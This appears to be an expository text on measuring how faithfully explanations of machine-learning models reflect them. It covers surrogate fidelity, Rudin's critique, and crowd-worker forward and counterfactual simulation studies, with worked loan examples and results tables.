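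Prescriptivity is agreement on outputs at one carefully chosen input, so external and internal fidelity are less distinct than you'd expect from their names. An ordinary fidelity test would also have exposed the postcode tree if its inputs had included people like T.

When the target model is itself made of rules, researchers can compare its rules directly with those in the explanation. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) do this for random forests, collections of decision trees that vote, by counting how many trees share at least one condition with the extracted rules and how many contain one of the rules in full.

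### Studies that measured both

Bonasera and Carrizosa compared four ways of extracting up to four rules from forests of 500 small trees, on 14 two-class datasets. Their own method selects the rules by integer programming.

| Method | Decisions that differ from the forest's | Trees sharing a condition | Trees sharing a full rule | Feature overlap (F-score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer programming | 10.7% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 0.55 |
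| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.57 |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.15 |

The last column compares the features in the rules with the 5% of features that the forest's own importance scores ranked highest.

SIRUS matched the forest's decisions best and had the best feature overlap, but it shared a condition with the fewest trees. Its external fidelity therefore seems high, while the evidence on its internal fidelity is mixed. Bonasera and Carrizosa attribute the low share of matching trees to SIRUS's short rules. Another possible reason is that SIRUS splits only at certain preset values. A rule that tests for debt above 40% of income presumably doesn't count as sharing a condition with a tree that splits at 41%. I wouldn't conclude from these figures that SIRUS gives the wrong reasons.

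The clearest evidence comes from language models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether researchers can learn about a closed model, which they can only query, by studying an open one as a surrogate. Nobody trained the surrogates to imitate their targets, so any agreement arises because the models learned similar things. The study covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, but not the Claude or GPT-5 families, which don't provide the probabilities the test needs.

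The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' changes, so it is high if the same sentences affect both models' log-odds.

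Median fidelity over all pairs of models was 0.72 for prediction and 0.45 for attribution. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17. Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap, at least for sentences, because repeated measurements put the highest achievable score at 0.91 or more.

However, much of the agreement on predictions exists because both models tend to know the right answer. They lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes and towards "no" when it is no, which raises the correlation whatever their reasons. The gap nearly disappears among questions with the same true answer:

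| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the last two rows may be too low, because keeping only the questions that both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, the results show that shared correct answers can inflate agreement on decisions, as they did for trees extracted from networks, but they don't support a general rule that models agree more on decisions than on reasons.

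Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models' attention patterns, which describe how strongly a model draws on each part of the text when processing the others. These patterns were very similar across the open models (median 0.90) but predicted almost nothing about which deletions mattered (0.002). Similar attention patterns are therefore little evidence that the same parts of the text drive two models' answers.

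An open model can still be a useful guide in some cases. On the one-third of questions where one part of the prompt most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Random choice would give 29%, and picking by word overlap gave 63%. On the other questions, Qwen's rate fell to 47%.

The two kinds of fidelity can also differ in the other direction. Amparore and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction about one person's caffeine use. The linear model built from SHAP's output matched the forest's decisions near that person poorly, scoring 0.375 compared with 0.762 for LIME. But it was better than LIME at locating the point where the forest's decision would change. The researchers suggest that the forest's boundary may be curved there, so that a straight line can match the nearest part of it and still misclassify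 much of the neighbourhood.

### Checking the methods behind the measures

Most of these measures use one explanation method to check another, so a low overlap between f and g could be SHAP's fault.

SHAP's results can vary from run to run. Computing its values exactly requires 2ᶠ evaluations for F features, but the standard software caps the number of evaluations and, by default, relies on random samples above 11 features. Amparore and colleagues found that both LIME and SHAP sometimes listed different top features when rerun on the same prediction. When this happens, even comparing f with itself would give an overlap below 100%. The bank should run that comparison first, because its score is the highest any surrogate could reasonably reach.

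The surrogate can be unstable too. *φ-Table* (2025) refitted linear surrogates on resampled data and found that fidelity didn't determine how much the coefficients varied. Surrogates for models of concrete strength and Californian house prices both had moderate fidelity, but the coefficients were stable for concrete strength and the least stable in the experiment for house prices. If the coefficients change with every refit, the refitted surrogates can't all describe what the target model relies on.

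Even a stable SHAP score is easy to misread. A positive score for a feature doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out. In a task about such changes, a software agent was at least 92.9% accurate with LIME's explanations and at most 64.9% with SHAP's. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour.

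Velmurugan and colleagues test explanation methods on decision trees, where the path an input takes shows which features determined the prediction. If a tree diagnosed diabetes from a patient's glucose level and number of pregnancies, a good explanation should list only those two features. The bank could test SHAP this way on its own surrogate before using it to compare the surrogate with f. But Velmurugan and colleagues found neither LIME nor SHAP clearly better, and they warn that a method that works on a simple tree may fail on a complicated network.

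The bank could also skip attribution methods and change one entry at a time, as with Q's postcode. This fails when either of two reasons would be enough for rejection. If f rejects anyone with missed payments or high debt, and an applicant has both, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly. For example, she reports that a list of three rules,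 based mainly on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match a model almost perfectly while using completely different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Conversely, a surrogate can agree closely with a model and still conceal the model's use of a protected attribute. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

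Rudin's first argument is right about surrogates that cover every input. If the bank's tree matched f on every possible application, the bank should use the tree instead. But an explanation that covers only some inputs can match f perfectly on those inputs without making f unnecessary. The point about the other 10% is also weaker for anyone who can run f. The bank can check whether the surrogate matches f on a particular application, and withhold the explanation if it doesn't. That check can't detect when the surrogate matches f for the wrong reason, so her second argument is harder to answer.

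One reply is to accept degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. They also question Rudin's alternative, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had treated attention as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on that. The warning is fair for attention, but it applies less to three rules that anyone can apply by hand. Oh adds that science often makes progress with simplified models, and accepts approximate explanations if people acknowledge their limits and test them. But Oh mainly has in mind scientists who use a model to learn about nature and can check its suggestions by experiment, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know about the model itself.

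A second reply is to make claims only where agreement is high. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) let users set the minimum fidelity and coverage for each rule. This helps with the 10% of cases where the surrogate is wrong, but not with the town's postcode tree, because both of the tree's rules match f on every past applicant they cover while giving the wrong reason.

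Some uses of an explanation may not require it to give the model's actual reasons. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw heat maps of the regions that influenced the system. That is good evidence that the heat maps were useful but not that they were faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows.

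Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change. Agreement on past cases isn't enough for this. The bank could use the postcode tree to forecast how many of next month's applicants f will reject, as long as they resemble past applicants. But if Q relied on the tree and moved to North, f would reject Q again. The bank couldn't use the tree to write rejection notices either, because they would give postcode as the reason, and f doesn't use postcode.

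## Asking crowd workers to predict the model's decision

The town's postcode tree gave the wrong reason for rejections, but the bank could run it to see which decisions it implied. A set of highlighted words can't be run this way. For example, one film review begins by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, then complains that the film has none of his best comedy. A neural network classified the review as positive, and an explanation method highlighted "funniest" and "hilarious" as important words. Most readers would see at once what went wrong because they know that "hilarious" is usually praise, but that information isn't in the highlighting.

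Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a highlight as a binary mask, a list with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. The mask doesn't record which class a word supports, how much it counts, or what the model would do with a different text. Readers also have to guess whether the model reduced the text to the marked words and then decided, or decided first and marked some of the evidence afterwards. The rest of the text is irrelevant to the decision in the first case but may matter in the second.

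### Forward simulation and its formula

Forward simulation, the test proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gets a decision out of such an explanation by asking a person for one:

1. Show the person an input and the explanation of f's decision on it, but not f itself or the decision.
2. Ask which decision f made.
3. Compare the answer with f's actual decision, whether or not f was right.

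For the Steve Martin review, the correct answer is "positive" because the model classified it as positive, even though the review is negative. Researchers still score the test this way. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests explanations of a bird classifier, and a participant who names the right species gets no credit for simulation if the classifier named a different one.

The score is the fidelity formula with people's predictions in place of a surrogate's. If m people see each of n inputs, simulation accuracy is

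S = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[hᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ)]

where hᵢⱼ is the prediction that the j-th person makes for input xᵢ after seeing its explanation. Suppose the bank shows three applications to five readers each, with one entry highlighted:

| Application | Highlighted entry | Decision of f | Readers who predicted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | missed payments: 3 | reject | 5 of 5 |
| V | income: 95,000 | approve | 4 of 5 |
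| W | credit history: 4 years | reject | 2 of 5 |

S is 11/15, or 73%. Readers did badly on W because they couldn't tell whether f treats four years as long or short.

A majority vote would score 67%, since most readers were right on two of the three applications. The gap between the two scores can be much larger. If three out of five readers were right on each application, S would be 60% but a majority vote would score 100%. S is the better measure of how well a single reader can predict the model's decisions from an explanation.

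### Nguyen's experiment

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used forward simulation to compare several ways of choosing which words to highlight. The target models were two neural networks. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with 83.2% accuracy on 370 test reviews, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 93.9% accuracy on 717 test posts.

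There were four ways of choosing words:

- **Random:** pick any words from the text.
- **LIME:** pick the words that most support f's prediction according to LIME, which used 500 altered copies of the text in one version and 5,000 in another.
- **Omission:** delete each word in turn and pick those whose deletion most reduces f's probability for the class it predicted.
- **Saliency:** pick the words with the highest gradients, meaning those where a small change in the word's value would most increase that output.

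Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower saw the full text with 10 or 20 words highlighted. They guessed the network's output and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each item, at $0.03 per judgement.

Nguyen sampled up to 50 texts each of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. For film reviews, a false positive is a negative review that the network classified as positive, and a false negative is the reverse. The network had made only 31 mistakes of each kind, so Nguyen used all of them, plus 50 of each kind of correct prediction, for a total of 162 reviews. Each review had ten versions (five sets of highlights at two lengths), and five workers judged each version, which gave 8,100 judgements. The 144 newsgroup posts gave another 7,200 judgements. The workers' pay comes to about $460 in total.

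Workers had to pass a quiz before starting, and one in five of their later tasks was a test question with an obvious answer, such as a simple review with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted. The instructions and test questions included cases where the classifier was wrong, so that workers understood they were predicting a program's output rather than labelling the text themselves.

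These are the overall results:

| Highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The scores for random words are about what someone could get without any explanation. The network called exactly half of the sampled reviews positive, so blind guessing would score 50%. It put 85 of the 144 newsgroup posts in the same class, so always guessing that class would score 59%. All the real methods did clearly better, but the differences between the best three were small and varied between the datasets. Highlighting 20 words instead of 10 didn't help much. With saliency on film reviews, accuracy was 85.6% for 10 words and 84.7% for 20.

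The split by outcome is more informative. These are the results for film reviews with ten words highlighted:

| Highlighted words | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 65.2% | 48.4% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 84.8% | 79.6% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 90.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Omission | 93.2% | 91.6% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
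| Saliency | 94.0% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 72.9% |

Nguyen considers the network's mistakes the most revealing cases, because a worker can match a correct prediction by reading the text and ignoring the highlights. To predict a mistake, the worker has to recognize from the highlights that the network was wrong. With saliency, workers predicted over three quarters of the mistakes, which is good evidence that they learned something about the network from the highlights.

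Workers don't seem to have read the film reviews very closely, though. With ten random words highlighted, their answers matched the review's true sentiment only about 55% of the time. They were paid three cents a review, so many may have looked at little besides the highlighted words. Newsgroup posts were easier to classify. On true positives, workers matched the network 66.4% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 65.2% with words chosen by omission.

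The percentages are also less certain than you would expect from the number of judgements. The 94.0% for true positives comes from 250 judgements but only 50 reviews. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would be about 90% to 96%. But workers who see the same review and the same highlights tend to give the same answer. If they always did, there would be only 50 independent results, and the interval would be 84% to 98%. The actual interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

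### How the choice of reviews sets the score

Mistakes made up 38% of the reviews in the experiment (62 of 162) but only 17% of the test set (62 of 370). Because workers did worse on mistakes, this lowered the overall score. We can estimate what it would have been with the real mix, assuming that half of the test reviews were positive, as in the dataset as a whole. These are the figures for ten saliency words:

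| Outcome | Reviews in the experiment | Reviews in the test set | Simulation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 50 | 154 | 94.0% |
| True negatives | 50 | 154 | 87.2% |
| False positives | 31 | 31 | 81.9% |
| False negatives | 31 | 31 | 72.9% |
| Weighted by the experiment | 162 | | 85.6% |
| Weighted by the test set | | 370 | 88.4% |

The workers, the highlights and the network are the same in both cases, but the score is almost three points higher with the real mix of correct predictions and mistakes. It would have been 90.6% with only correct predictions and 77.4% with only mistakes.

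The mix can change which method scores higher. LIME with 5,000 copies scores 86.0% in the experiment, slightly higher than saliency, but 88.2% with the real mix, slightly lower than saliency. Neither difference means much, but a researcher who reported only one overall score could conclude that either method was better, depending on the mix.

The higher score is a better estimate of how often workers would predict the network's decision on ordinary reviews, but a worse test of the explanations. Someone who always recognised a review's true sentiment and ignored the highlights would match the network on 83.2% of the test set, which is the network's accuracy. Saliency's 88.4% is only about five points higher. In the experiment, the same person would score 62%, which leaves much more room for the highlights to improve predictions. Nguyen was right to include so many of the network's mistakes,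 but the overall score should be reported alongside the scores for each outcome.

### Making explanations worse on purpose

If simulation accuracy measures the quality of explanations, it should fall when someone spoils them. Nguyen took the ten saliency words for each film review and replaced some of them with random words. Averaged over the four outcomes as in the main experiment, the results are:

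| Random words among the ten | Simulation accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 2 | 79.9% |
| 4 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 73.8% |
| 8 | 64.6% |
| 10 (the random method) | 53.0% |

Accuracy fell at every step, as it should, but slowly. Workers with only two genuine words out of ten were still right nearly two thirds of the time. A single word such as "terrific" can be enough for a worker to predict the network's output, so the other nine hardly matter. A score of 75% could therefore come from an explanation in which four of the ten words are wrong.

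In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version in which participants had no such knowledge to rely on. They generated wavy curves and added a peak or a valley to each at a random position. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The curves had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to know where to look. The researchers shifted the heat map sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness, with 20 practice curves followed by 20 test curves.

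| Correctness of the heat map | Average simulation accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Here a 30% loss of correctness was enough to bring people close to chance (50%), and making the heat map even less correct had no clear further effect. The study couldn't establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real. The effect of an error in an explanation therefore depends a lot on the task and on whether the remaining correct parts give a reader enough information.

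Nguyen also checked whether workers did better with explanations that score well on automatic tests. One test deletes words in order of importance until the prediction changes, and records the share of words deleted. For film reviews, the prediction changed after 6% of the words were deleted in the order given by saliency, compared with 68% in random order. Another test, AOPC, averages the fall in the network's probability over the first ten deletions.

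Nguyen calls the correlations with simulation accuracy moderate, though some are weak. For film reviews, the rank correlation with AOPC was 0.37 on false negatives and 0.29 on false positives, but only about 0.15 on correct predictions. For newsgroup posts, it was 0.34 on false negatives and −0.16 on true positives, where workers did slightly worse with explanations that scored better. With five workers per item, accuracy on an item can take only six values, and this noise probably weakens the correlations. But the film figures include the random highlights, which do badly on both kinds of test and so probably strengthen the correlations.

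A larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), found no such relationship. It tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people, who studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on new images shown without explanations. None of the automatic faithfulness measures seemed to predict which explanation methods would help. Deletion tests are much cheaper than paying people, but these results don't support using them instead.

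### A correct highlight that misleads readers

One film review shows how an explanation can do well on a deletion test but mislead readers about the model's decision. The review was negative, but the network classified it as positive. The omission method highlighted ten words: "believes", "become", "hair", "unhappy", "quentin", "directed", "runs", "filled", "fiction" and "clint". Most workers guessed that the network had classified the review as negative.

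Their guess was sensible, because "unhappy" is the only word on the list with an obvious sentiment. But the network had learned from its training reviews to treat words like "quentin" and "clint" as positive, presumably because those reviews praised films by Quentin Tarantino and Clint Eastwood. The highlighted words did push the network towards "positive", but the highlighting didn't show the direction, and nobody could work it out without having seen the training data.

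This is also the kind of quirk an explanation should reveal. A network that rates any review mentioning Clint as positive will make more mistakes, and a developer would want to know. Yet the highlight scores low because the quirk is strange. If the word "hilarious" had caused the same mistake, as it did with Steve Martin, the highlight would probably have scored well.

An email in the newsgroup data caused the same problem. The text makes it clear that the email came from the atheism group, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions", "seminary" and "proofs". All were more common in the Christianity group, but most wouldn't suggest Christianity to someone unfamiliar with the data, and workers guessed that the network had chosen atheism.

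Nguyen suggests showing how often each highlighted word occurs in each class, or which training documents most influenced the prediction. Either would have helped with "clint". Marking each word as positive or negative would help too, but if ten words were marked "positive", readers could copy the answer without learning anything about the network.

### The dispute over human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg seem to contradict themselves about tests like Nguyen's. In their guidelines for evaluating faithfulness, they write that human judgement should play no part, because it measures plausibility. Yet in the same paper, they present forward simulation as a way to obtain decisions from explanations that can't be run, and cite Nguyen's experiment as an example.

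The guideline's heading, which is narrower than its text, rules out only human judgement on the *quality* of an explanation. Nguyen's workers made predictions rather than judging quality, and their predictions were checked against the network's output. They also didn't need to understand the model already, as someone judging faithfulness would.

So the two passages are compatible on the narrow reading, but the worry behind the guideline remains. Workers bring their own ideas of what the model *should* do, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to exclude when they kept true labels out of faithfulness tests. The "quentin" highlight correctly showed which words mattered, but it got a low score because it was implausible.

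An unfaithful explanation can also get a high score. Suppose readers saw Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, which fall on content words when the model is right and on punctuation when it is wrong. Readers who noticed the pattern could judge the review for themselves and reverse their answer whenever punctuation was highlighted. They would predict the model's decisions almost perfectly, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

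Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already warned that tests on people can reward explanations for matching what users expect, at the expense of fidelity. Herman thought the problem would grow because researchers publish and copy the methods that score best. Herman proposed that researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can, such as a decision tree 40 questions deep, and measure its fidelity by computer. They would then simplify it for readers, perhaps by cutting it to ten questions, and test only that step on people. This works well for trees but is harder to apply to highlights, which give no decisions to compare with the model's until a person reads them.

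Others see no conflict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats forward simulation as a special case of testing faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. This is reasonable as long as researchers report the score as a property of the explanation and a particular group of readers together, rather than of the explanation alone.

### Rating an explanation and predicting with it

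Asking people to judge an explanation's quality often gives different results from asking them to predict the model's decision. A rating can't be wrong, so people can give high ratings to bad explanations. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) defends simulation as one of the few tests on people that measures more than their preferences.

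Nguyen's confidence ratings support this. On film reviews, average confidence was only slightly higher with saliency (3.70 out of 5) than with random words (3.40), although accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. With ten random words, workers were most confident (3.53) on false negatives, the positive reviews that the network had called negative, but they predicted only 35.5% of these decisions correctly. They probably recognised some praise and assumed that the network had called the review positive.

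Baer and colleagues found the same when they asked people whether they understood how the AI worked. Of those shown fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed, but so did 37% of those shown heat maps that were 55% correct, although that group predicted barely better than chance. Ratings correlated somewhat with accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but otherwise mostly hardly at all. Ratings are therefore least useful when the explanation is bad, which is when people most need a warning. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also concluded that ratings of explanations don't predict how much they help in simulation tests.

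Some experiments use both kinds of question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people the highlights from two classifiers that had given a text the same label, and asked which classifier seemed more reasonable. This is a judgement of quality, but it has a right answer because one classifier was deliberately made worse. In a separate task, people saw only the highlighted fragments and guessed the document's class. The explanation gained points if the guess matched the classifier's prediction. Hiding the rest of the text stops people from answering by reading it, but their knowledge of what the fragments usually mean still affects the guess.

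They also took confidence into account. A prediction that matched the classifier's earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if not, and a mismatch lost the same amount. Suppose three out of five people match the classifier without being sure, and the other two are confidently wrong. Simulation accuracy is 60%, but the average score is −0.1. This score is useful if confident misunderstandings do more harm than hesitant ones, as they might for a judge or a loan officer.

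### What a low score leaves undecided

Simulation accuracy can be low because readers don't understand an explanation, whereas a surrogate's low fidelity is due to the surrogate alone. Colin and colleagues point out that on their own measure, an accurate explanation that nobody can follow does as badly as a clear but inaccurate one.

Baer's study shows that readers can fail to predict a model's decisions even when the explanations are correct. Of the 51 people who saw heat maps that were fully correct about where to look, only 23 predicted the AI's decision on at least 16 of the 20 test curves. Many of the others did little better than chance. Across the whole study, 23 people described the AI's method only in terms of the highlighting, for example saying that it focused on the hot areas. They seem not to have realised that they should look at the shape of the curve underneath.

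People can also misread highlights in more subtle ways. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave 50 crowd workers sentences in which darker shading meant that a word was more important to a model. The shading was random, and the workers only had to rate how important a given word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings depended on the shading but also on irrelevant factors. For example, they rated short words lower and words with strong sentiment higher. Showing importance with bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of word length. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that how neighbouring words are marked also changes how important a word seems. Two displays of the same importance scores could therefore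 get different simulation accuracies.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers images that a classifier had got wrong, together with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. In one experiment, workers who also saw heat maps of the regions that mattered to the classifier chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those who didn't. In another, the figures were 63% and 73%. Shen and Huang offer three possible reasons: the heat maps weren't accurate enough, heat maps are a poor way to convey the information, or the methods that produce them work badly when the classifier is wrong. Their data aren't enough to tell which of these is responsible.

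One way to narrow down the cause of a low score is to test readers on explanations known to be correct. The bank could use its three-rule list as the target model and highlight the entries that each rule tested. If readers can't predict the rule list's decisions from those highlights, the display or the instructions need work, and a low score for the network's highlights is little evidence about the network's explanations. If they can, the network's highlights are the more likely cause, though the network may also be too complicated for a few highlighted entries to convey what it will do. Nguyen's test questions were a check of this kind, and workers did very well on them. But those questions highlighted words like "brilliant", which made them far easier than examples that highlighted "quentin" and "clint".

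## Separating what the explanation adds from what the reader already knows

High scores in forward simulation can also mislead, because readers have two ways to predict a model's decisions without learning anything about the model.

One way to predict a model's decisions without using its explanations is to guess the true label. Suppose a bank's network is right about 900 of 1,000 past loans, and an experienced loan officer can always tell who will repay. She ignores the explanations and answers "approve" for the people who repaid and "reject" for everyone else. She matches the network on the 900 loans it got right and misses the other 100, so her simulation accuracy is 90%. If the test instead contains 50 loans that the network got right and 50 that it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%.

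This matters even if her knowledge is imperfect. If she recognises the true label 80% of the time, she scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on the original loans and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% on the balanced ones. But balancing brings her score down to 50% only if she is equally accurate on the loans f gets right and the loans it gets wrong. If the loans f gets wrong are also harder for her, so that she labels 70% of them correctly and 90% of the others, she scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% without knowing anything about f.

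The other way is to read the decision off the explanation. LIME's output can include an estimate of the model's probability, and a reader who sees "probability of default: 0.83" can predict the decision without using the rest of the explanation. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, an explanation that encodes only the model's prediction. If the bank put a red dot on every rejected application, readers would score 100%, but they wouldn't learn how to predict f's decision on a new application that hadn't been marked.

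Some recent tests are open to both problems. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 texts from each dataset, then saw explanations of the same texts and predicted the model's output. The models classified 80% to 90% of the texts correctly, so anyone who knew the true labels could have scored that much by giving them as predictions. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the choice between classes, which probably revealed many of the answers.

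### Hase and Bansal's four controls

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal ran the first simulation tests to combine four controls against these problems.

They kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. In earlier experiments, including Nguyen's, readers saw an explanation of the same decision they were supposed to predict. With separate inputs, readers have to learn something from the explanations that applies to new cases.

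They also measured how well people predicted f's decisions without explanations. Someone who sees 16 of the bank's decisions may notice, even without an explanation, that f rejects everyone with three missed payments. A score of 71% after reading explanations is little evidence that they helped if the same person scored 70% before.

The test inputs included equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The two target models were about 81% and 83% accurate, so without this balance, someone could have scored that high just by guessing the correct label for each input. The balance also splits the model's decisions evenly between the two classes, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

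Finally, readers had to answer for every input, because otherwise an explanation that covers very few inputs can score very well. Suppose an anchor applies to 20 of 100 inputs, and a reader who uses it is right on 19 of them. She scores 95% if she can skip the other 80, but only about 59% if she has to guess on them and gets about half right.

### The phases of the test

The forward simulation test had four phases:

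1. Readers study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's decisions.
2. They predict the model's decisions on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the decisions on the same new inputs again.

Participants couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. The effect of the explanations is their accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2.

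Hase and Bansal also ran what they believe was the first counterfactual simulation test of machine-learning models. In this test, a reader sees an input, the model's decision on it and an explanation of that decision, then predicts what the model would decide if the input changed in a particular way. For example, if f rejected an applicant who earns 42,000 and has missed three payments, the reader might have to predict whether f would still reject her if she had missed only one. The score is the share of changed inputs for which the reader predicts the model's decision correctly.

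In this test, the reader already knows the model's decision on the original input and has to predict its decision on a changed version, so the explanation can reveal the original decision without giving away the answer. Hase and Bansal chose changes that reversed the model's decision half the time, so a reader who always repeated the original decision would score 50%. Readers made their predictions first without the explanations and then with them.

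Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to find a change that would reverse the model's decision. Hase and Bansal supplied the changes themselves because that is easier on a large scale. They altered one to three features of a census record at random, or replaced up to five words of a film review with similar words. The word replacements produced some sentences that nobody would write.

### Two clear gains and many uncertain ones

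The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After training and a screening test, they took the tests in person and gave 2,166 responses. One target model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned over $50,000.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototype, decision boundary, and a composite of the other four. The prototype method shows the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends by reversing the decision.

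The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The first two result columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
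| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the gains are statistically significant: LIME on census records (+11.25 points, p = .014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (+9.53 points, p = .032). Readers did better than 50% even without explanations, either because they had learned from the examples or because the cases the model got wrong were also hard for them. The test therefore needs a baseline as well as balanced inputs.

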